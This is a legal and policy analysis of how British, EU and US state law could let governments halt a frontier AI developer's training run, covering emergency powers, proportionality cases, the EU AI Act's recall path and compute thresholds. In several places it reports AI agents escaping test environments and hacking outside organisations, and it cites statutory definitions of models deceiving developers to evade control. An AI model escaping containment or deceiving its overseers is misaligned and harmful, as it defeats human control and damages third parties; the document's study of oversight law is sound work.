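Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations: an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it; and the need for them is urgent. The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting might cause serious damage. The Act's only evidence standard is that whoever makes the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable minister could have been satisfied on the material available.

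"About to occur" may not require imminent harm, because an emergency is defined as a threat of damage, not the damage itself. The minister could argue that the developer's research is a situation occurring now that may cause deaths later. This argument is close to the American waste cases, in which the threat had to be present but the harm could be distant. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's guidance on emergencies, accepts that ministers can use the powers pre-emptively, but describes them as a last resort. The developer would answer that "threatens" must mean more than "could conceivably lead to", because otherwise every chemical plant would be a permanent emergency.

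Faster research is weak evidence of a threat to anything on the Act's list. A trend in a dangerous ability would be better evidence. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported such a trend from the government's own AI Security Institute. The length of cyberattack tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Ministers did not treat this as an emergency under the Act, and a company could point that out if they later used similar figures to justify acting against that company alone.

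Under the necessity condition, new regulations can be necessary if relying on existing legislation, or finding out whether it applies, would risk serious delay, or if that legislation "might be insufficiently effective". The last ground is easy to satisfy for AI because it requires only that existing law "might" fall short, and no British statute clearly lets a minister halt a training run.

Urgency is harder to show, because the British Parliament can legislate very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day so that ministers could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. President Truman lost his steel case because Congress had given him no such power, but a British government with a majority can get that power from Parliament over a weekend. If a trend leaves several months to act, the minister would have to explain why Parliament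 couldn't pass a short Act on AI training in that time.

### What the regulations can do, and for how long

Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can ban specified activities, override other statutes, and requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". A minister could therefore forbid training runs above a certain size, take over a data centre or order a company to delete a model's weights. The regulations can't introduce conscription, ban strikes, or amend the Human Rights Act or the emergency powers themselves. The maximum prison sentence for breaching them is three months, so if a company were determined to resist, the government would probably rely more on controlling the machines than on prosecuting anyone.

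Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that each provision is "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency it addresses, and must declare this in an opening statement.

The government must then put the regulations before Parliament as soon as it reasonably can. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament has to be recalled if it is away for more than a few days. The two Houses can also amend the regulations, which they can't normally do with rules that ministers make. Even with approval, the regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones, but these must meet the same conditions and be approved by both Houses again, so a three-month halt would need at least three sets.

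### Why ministers did not use the Act for Covid-19

The pandemic clearly met the definition of an emergency, but the government never used the Act's emergency powers against it. Ministers imposed the first English lockdown in March 2020 under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had updated in 2008 to cover new epidemics. The Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in under a week, gave them other powers.

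The official explanation was that the legal conditions weren't met. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. Public health law already allowed most of the restrictions, and there was time to pass a bill for the rest, so a court might have found emergency regulations unnecessary or not urgent.

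Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thought ministers had chosen the 1984 Act to avoid scrutiny. Under its urgent procedure, they had 28 days to get Parliament's approval, not counting recesses, and MPs could not amend the rules. The Commons did not vote on the March lockdown until May. The Court of Appeal held later that year that the 1984 Act authorised the lockdown. That supports the government's legal choice but doesn't rule out that ministers made it partly to avoid scrutiny.

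Under this precedent, the earlier officials detect a danger from trend evidence, the more time Parliament has to act and the weaker the case for emergency regulations. A government might have to wait until the danger was close before it could use the Act, or persuade Parliament to pass a new law. The minister's case would be stronger for AI in one respect, because officials had a suitable statute in 2020 but would have almost no existing law to use for a training run.

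### "Threatening the life of the nation"

The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 made enforceable in British courts, defines an emergency more strictly. Article 15 lets a government suspend some rights in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights described such an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community.

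Britain relied on Article 15 after the attacks of September 2001, when Parliament allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if they could not deport them. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), known as the Belmarsh judgment after the London prison that held many of the detainees, eight of nine Law Lords accepted that an emergency existed. They regarded the question as largely political and gave ministers great latitude. Only Lord Hoffmann disagreed, because he thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

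The government still lost because detention was poorly suited to the emergency it had described. British suspects posed a similar danger but stayed free, and foreign suspects could leave for any country that would take them and plot from there. Seven of the Law Lords considered the scheme disproportionate or discriminatory. An AI developer could make the same argument if ministers halted its research but left an equally advanced rival alone.

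The detainees took their case to the European Court, which agreed in 2009 that there had been an emergency, even though al-Qaeda had carried out no attack in Britain before the government suspended the right. The court said a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike". This helps a minister who has a forecast, but the British and European judges had intelligence about people actively planning attacks, which is much stronger evidence than a chart of research speed.

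Ministers could probably halt a training run without derogating from the Convention under Article 15. The main right at stake would be the protection of property in Article 1 of the First Protocol, which covers companies as well as people. It lets governments control the use of property in the general interest, provided the rules strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. A temporary ban on training would be such a control, and the government might not have to compensate the owner. If ministers took the chips permanently, they would normally have to pay an amount reasonably related to the chips' value, whatever the wording of the Civil Contingencies Act allows.

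The choice of legal route affects what a court can do about a breach of the Convention. Judges can strike down emergency regulations that violate it, but they can only declare a special Act of Parliament incompatible, and the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. A government that expected a serious legal challenge would have another reason to prefer an Act passed in one day.

### Bank Mellat and the four stages

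The leading British case on proportionality, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), also concerned a government that had singled out one company. In 2009 the Treasury banned British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because the bank might help finance nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in the case and found the ban unlawful by five votes to four.

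Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, and Lord Reed, who dissented on the result, agreed on four questions the court should ask. EU law has a similar test. Suppose ministers halt one company's training in Britain for three months.

**Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?** Protecting lives or essential services is important enough. Describing the aim as "slowing down AI" would be riskier, because that doesn't identify who would be safer.

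**Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?** The halt must help reduce the danger, but it doesn't have to remove it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that ministers rejected a proposed power to shut down AI systems in September 2026. They argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available or others developed it abroad. The company's lawyers would quote that argument against the halt. Ministers could reply that this company is ahead of its rivals and that three months would let officials test its model and repair weak points in public computer systems. At the test case's pace, the halt would delay one and a half rounds of improvements, so ministers would need a plan for using the time.

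Bank Mellat won largely on this point. The Treasury had said that any Iranian bank might unwittingly handle payments for weapons, but it imposed the ban on only one. The majority found no good reason for the difference. A minister would need evidence that this developer is more dangerous than the others, such as a much faster speed-up or poorer security.

**Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim?** The alternatives include monthly measurements, access for government testers, and a limit on the computing power the model's own experiments may use. Ministers don't have to choose a milder measure that would unacceptably compromise the aim. The case for a halt would be much stronger if the company had refused to let testers in, and weak if nobody had asked it to.

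**Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the company?** The company would have idle chips and could lose staff and some of its lead. The court would weigh this harm against the severity and likelihood of the danger and how much three months would reduce it. A fixed end date and compensation would both help the government's case. The court would examine trend evidence most closely at this stage, because a small, unmeasured reduction in risk is hard to weigh against a large, certain loss.

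A separate majority, of six to three, held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before imposing the ban. The bank claimed more than £1 billion in damages, and the government settled in 2019.

British courts don't always look this closely. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld sanctions on Eugene Shvidler, a businessman with links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich, by four votes to one. The majority gave ministers a wide margin on foreign policy and accepted that sanctions on one person could be worthwhile as part of a larger programme. The government would cite that case to defend halting one AI developer, but the sanctions programme covered well over a thousand people and companies. Unless the halt were part of a plan for the whole industry, it would look more like the ban on Bank Mellat.

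### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closer than any other British statute to giving the government power over AI companies, but it concerns who controls them. A minister can review a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of a company or an asset, for example by buying more than 25 per cent of a company's shares. Buyers must notify the government in advance of many deals in sensitive sectors, including AI.

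The evidence standards rise as the case proceeds. To call in a deal for review, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion about the deal and the risk it may create. To block it or impose lasting conditions, the minister must find it more likely than not that a trigger event has happened or is planned and that it creates a risk to national security. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the minister must find that a risk probably exists, not that harm will probably occur. The minister must also reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

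Under the Act, assets include information and techniques with economic value, which would cover model weights. The government first used the Act to block a deal in 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A developer that licensed its model to a foreign buyer could expect similar scrutiny.

A company that trains its own model isn't acquiring anything, so there is no trigger event. A minister might instead look at the transactions around the training run. Buying chips or leasing a data centre can count as acquiring an asset, and a new investor might buy a quarter of the company. But any order would have to address a risk arising from that deal, and the deal hasn't created the risk if the research would be just as dangerous under the old owners.

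Where the Act applies, it gives ministers strong protection in court. In December 2022 they ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders under sanctions, to sell Upp, a small broadband provider in eastern England. LetterOne argued that milder safeguards would have been enough and that the forced sale breached its property rights. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2024, giving great weight to the government's assessment of the risk. The case was the first full challenge to an order under the Act, and its outcome suggests that a clear statutory scheme with its own proportionality test is legally much safer for a government than an improvised ban.

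### AI legislation and power over data centres

The Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models when it took office in 2024, but by autumn 2026 it had not passed a dedicated AI statute. The most important changes were instead in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. Narayan told the committee examining the bill that it would extend existing cyber-security rules to data centres, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. As introduced, the bill covered sites with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company ran the site only for itself.

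The bill would also let ministers give the companies it regulates binding directions for national security purposes. This power is aimed at threats to a company's network and information systems. A government amendment to the bill's overview clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), summarises it more broadly, as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A model that broke out of its test environment and took over other machines in the data centre would be such a threat to a company's systems, but the power would be much harder to apply to a model that did exactly what its developer wanted on well-protected machines.

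Several politicians wanted an explicit power to shut systems down, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one in the Commons. His amendment, as given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let regulations give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Even if Parliament had accepted the amendment, ministers would have had to write the regulations before anyone could use the power.

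The idea came back in the Lords, where members complained in July that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse (2026), *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed shutdown powers as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected his proposal within days. Its argument about models abroad is a good reason not to rely on a British switch to contain a model already running worldwide, but a much weaker reason to reject a switch for a system running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals.

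In October the government proposed a different power. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for UnHerd, Elle Smith (2026) reports that a new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving one day, 26 October, for real debate. She also warns that the clause might delay the arrival of new models in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese ones.

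The complaint is fair, since a power this wide deserves more than a day of scrutiny. The clause also depends on someone the bill regulates using the model, which matters for the test case because the developer has not released its model to anyone. Unless its own data centre brought the company within the rules, officials might have no right to see the records and would have to ask the company for them or ask Parliament for another law.

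## European Union: systemic risk, precaution and crisis powers

The European Union already has most of the powers that the British government asked Parliament for in October. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand records from any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can also test the models and have them taken off the market. The Act requires evidence of risk rather than of harm and has no imminence test. But the powers were written for models on the market, and the test case involves a model that hasn't been put on the market.

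### What counts as a systemic risk

The Commission's strongest powers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as a risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes businesses that build on the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set amount.

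The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" allows for trend evidence, and EU officials have already named the dangers in the test case. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the systemic risks. Pistillo (2025) notes in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that a voluntary code of practice from 2025 treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

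The value-chain requirement is a bigger obstacle. The developer could argue that a model without customers has no value chain for a risk to spread along. The Commission could reply that the model may pass its flaws on to a successor that customers will use, but that risk arguably comes from the successor.

### From an alert to a recall

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the escalation path in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

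| Step | Finding it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | A reasoned warning that the Commission may act on |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check whether the developer is complying | Documents and data by a deadline |
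| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, the evaluation must also raise "serious and substantiated concern" | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The panel consists of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. The Commission can act without an alert from the panel, and it can request information without any prior suspicion. It must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation.

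Read literally, Article 93 oddly sets a lower threshold for a recall than for mitigation, although a recall is far more drastic. The Commission can require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, whereas a recall need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect an evaluation first in all but the most urgent cases, because without one it would struggle to see why the recall was necessary.

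Although the article uses the word "requests", a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. It can also settle the case by making the developer's promises legally binding.

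### Amendments and first use

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Amendments it proposed in November 2025 became law on 27 July 2026. They gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses of AI but, as the law firm Steptoe points out, did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

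The amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally gives the office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. Its powers over those systems include on-site inspections and recurring penalties.

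In July, before the office's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Commission officials were already talking to both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

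The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office has announced no restriction or recall.

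Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question. The Act excludes research and testing before a model's release, but that exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is operating in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody meant these agents to leave the laboratory.

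### A model used only by its developer

The same uncertainty affects the test case. On the narrow reading, the developer has no duties for its new model until launch. The Act's scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The Act's definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

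Pistillo sets out a broader reading based on the difference between a model and a system. A system combines a model with the software, hardware and permissions that let it do things. The model in the test case writes code and designs experiments, so the developer has almost certainly built it into a system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service.

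Both sides can cite the recital. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The developer could also rely on an exemption for models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work on scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, while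 a model that helps train the company's next commercial product would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used for scientific research.

The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better. Under the narrow one, the Act could cover a company's modest internal tools but not the powerful general-purpose models that worry regulators most. But the broader reading depends on a step that appears only in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, and a company facing a billion-euro fine would press that point. No court has settled the question, and Pistillo treats it as open.

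Even the broader reading requires some connection to the EU. It could cover an American developer whose Dublin staff use the model or research it produced in California. The developer could then cut off the Dublin office and carry on, much as it could keep training without its foreign staff under an American export control letter.

The available measures also fit this case poorly, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its distribution, and this model has never left its developer. The Commission would do better to order a pause as a "mitigation measure", though that would require an evaluation first. It might instead use its new powers over AI systems, which extend to users inside the developer's own corporate group. EU product safety law lets authorities order a dangerous product destroyed or made inoperable, and the 2026 amendments let the AI Office use that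 power. This is the closest EU law comes to a stop order for an internal system, but it is untested and would apply only to systems within the Act's scope.

Getting the records would be easier if the developer already sold an older model in the EU. Companies that sign the code of practice must report how a model has helped develop other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six months. The Commission could learn about the speed-up from those reports and request more information on the ground that it was checking the older model's compliance.

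### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether the danger is real. The EU treaties mention the principle only in relation to the environment, but EU courts treat it as a general principle that also covers health and safety. They have not yet applied it to a general-purpose AI model.

The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Related drugs were a last resort for treating people, and scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect humans. Nobody had shown that this use had made a patient untreatable. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which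 had already banned the additive. The Council, where member states' ministers vote on EU law, still banned virginiamycin as a feed additive across the EU in December 1998.

Pfizer, the only producer, lost its challenge. The court held that the Council did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, but that it could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on "mere conjecture". The best scientific data available at the time had to provide adequate support for the existence of the risk, but did not have to prove it. The evidence in this case included resistant bacteria in farm animals, a plausible route to humans and an experiment on rats. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

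In the test case, the company's records alone would probably leave the Commission with only conjecture, because they show faster research rather than a danger. The Commission would need evidence comparable to the resistant bacteria and the rats, such as a laboratory demonstration that the model could evade its developer's controls. It would not need to show that anyone had already been harmed or give a precise probability of harm. This is less than the US Supreme Court required in the Benzene case and close to what the D.C. Circuit accepted for leaded petrol.

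An alert from the scientific panel would be valuable evidence, because courts expect independent experts to assess the risk before politicians decide how much of it to accept. If the panel reviewed the same records and found no danger, the Commission could still act, but it would have to answer the panel's scientific points.

The precautionary principle cannot replace the conditions set by a specific law. In *Fidenato* (2017), the Court of Justice held that Italy could not use precaution alone to justify an emergency ban on genetically modified maize, because the EU law governing such bans required an evident and serious risk. By the same logic, the Commission could not cite precaution to require mitigation without the "serious and substantiated concern" required by Article 93 of the AI Act.

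A precautionary measure can also stay in force for years before a court rules on its legality. The court's president refused to suspend the virginiamycin ban in June 1999, and Pfizer waited more than three years for the final judgment.

### Crisis powers

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly if severe difficulties arise in supplying certain products. The Commission proposes the measures, a qualified majority of member states approves them, and the European Parliament has no vote. The article sets no evidence standard and no time limit. Its second paragraph allows financial help for a member state hit by a disaster or another exceptional event beyond its control.

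In 2022 the Council used Article 122 to reduce demand for gas and cap the revenues of some electricity producers after Russia cut supplies. In December 2025 it used the article to prohibit the return of frozen Russian central bank assets, avoiding the unanimous renewals that EU sanctions require. Governments could cite that decision to argue that Article 122 supports outright prohibitions. The Parliament has resisted such uses, and in 2025 it sued over €150 billion of defence loans that the Council had approved under the article.

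If an AI-driven attack shut down payments or power stations, the Council could probably use Article 122 to ration electricity, including to data centres. Halting one company's research is much harder to describe as a response to the economic situation while the economy is working normally. Opponents would also argue that a permanent rule on AI training belongs in ordinary legislation, with a vote in Parliament.

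The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that began to apply in May 2026, has a more detailed trigger. It defines a crisis as an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event that has or may have a severe effect on the EU's internal market and disrupts free movement or supply chains. The Council can declare an emergency for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies for information about crisis-relevant goods and services. It can also ask them to prioritise certain orders, though they may decline.

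Legislators wrote the regulation to keep goods and workers moving, after governments closed borders and hoarded medical supplies during the pandemic. Like the Defense Production Act, it is poorly suited to stopping work, and it gives officials less power to compel. It also excludes semiconductors, so officials can't use it to ration AI chips. In the test case, nothing has been disrupted, and a steady trend in a company's records is hardly a sudden event.

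### National security

The EU has only the powers that its members have given it. They kept control of their armies and intelligence services, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union says that national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission therefore can't halt a training run on national security grounds, though it can consider public security when it assesses a systemic risk. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would stop applying to a model if a member state took over the developer's project and used the model only for defence.

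A national government could act under its own law against a data centre on its territory, but EU courts would still check whether the measure broke EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice let states order the mass retention of communications data for a limited time if they faced a serious threat to national security that was "genuine and present or foreseeable". The word "foreseeable" would help a minister relying on evidence of a trend, but the case concerned surveillance, and a court might require stronger evidence before letting a minister stop a business from operating.

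The division of powers also affects what evidence the Commission can obtain. If a national intelligence service learned of a plan to steal the model's weights, its government could refuse to share the evidence. If the Commission received the evidence and relied on it, its reasons would have to meet the standard set in *Kadi II*.

### Proportionality

EU courts apply a proportionality test close to the four-stage British one. When officials must make complex scientific judgements, EU courts usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. That is partly why the virginiamycin ban survived, even though it ended Pfizer's European market for the product as a feed additive.

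If the Act covers the developer, a request for its records would easily survive a legal challenge, but a three-month halt ordered without an evaluation would be vulnerable to one, because the Commission could have tested the model first. The developer's best argument would be that the halt does little to achieve its aim. If most of the research takes place in California, stopping the European part may barely slow the work overall, and the Commission would have to explain how the halt made anyone in Europe safer.

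## Numerical thresholds and discretionary standards in enacted AI laws

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross this numerical threshold. The Commission can require mitigation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern", a discretionary standard whose scope is uncertain until an official or a court applies it. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, a company that crosses the state's threshold must publish and report, but crossing it doesn't let officials stop the company's work.

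### Rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow set out the main theory of choosing between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Legislators who write the rule must work out the right number beforehand, but drivers and police officers then only have to check the speed. The standard takes less work to write, but drivers have to guess what it means, and courts have to work it out case by case. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense when the same situation comes up often, and standards when situations are rare and varied.

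Rules also miss cases that legislators did not foresee. A speed limit can allow someone to drive at 50 in thick fog but forbid someone rushing to hospital from driving at 60. Legislators can add exceptions, and Kaplow pointed out that a detailed rule may be more accurate than a standard that courts apply crudely. But legislators can only write exceptions for cases they anticipate, which is a serious limitation when the technology changes every few months.

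On this reasoning, a numerical threshold is a good way to decide which companies must file reports, because the question comes up with every large model. A halt would be rare and its circumstances hard to describe in advance, which favours a standard. But companies can't easily plan around a vague standard, and officials can more easily use one against a company they dislike.

### The numbers and what they trigger

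Legislators chose training compute, the total number of operations used in training, largely because developers know it early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but that people often discover these only after training or even release. A compute threshold can prompt a risk assessment before training starts, and it spares small companies that can't afford training runs above the threshold.

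| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | A published safety framework and reports to the state |
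| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that meet both tests to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

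California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The 50-person threshold has no special scientific basis. An earlier version of the bill used 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

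A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four types require actual harm, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

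This list left out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Legislators may not have foreseen such a case, or they may have decided that less harmful break-ins did not need reporting.

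New York's law became much more like California's when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, keeps a 72-hour deadline for ordinary incident reports, which is shorter than California's. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for proof. The 24-hour rule is the same as California's.

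One New York provision bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's dangers, so the provision only resembles a power to halt. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any fees owed.

The EU's voluntary code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

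In the test case, California officials might not learn of the speed-up. Faster research isn't itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the developer's quarterly summary might not mention it. Even if it did, the company could complete one and a half rounds of improvements between summaries. The developer would also have no incident to report. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the work posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk could tell the state attorney general and be protected from retaliation. But this protection covers only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover the engineer who keeps the charts.

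### The shutdown requirement that California rejected

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to describe when they would shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued for an injunction, but the bill did not let any official order a shutdown directly.

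The bill combined numerical thresholds with discretionary standards. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The list of critical harms ended with a catch-all for unforeseen dangers, which covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

The legislature passed the bill, although 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk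 settings. He didn't single out the shutdown requirement in his veto message.

Newsom turned to a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and he signed SB 53 that September. The new law used the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed, though a badly chosen threshold does less damage when it triggers a report than when it triggers liability and a duty to build a shutdown mechanism. But SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and the final version dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Two later California laws regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

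Newsom has since moved closer to the vetoed bill. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his administration recommended an emergency shutdown power.

### How compute thresholds age

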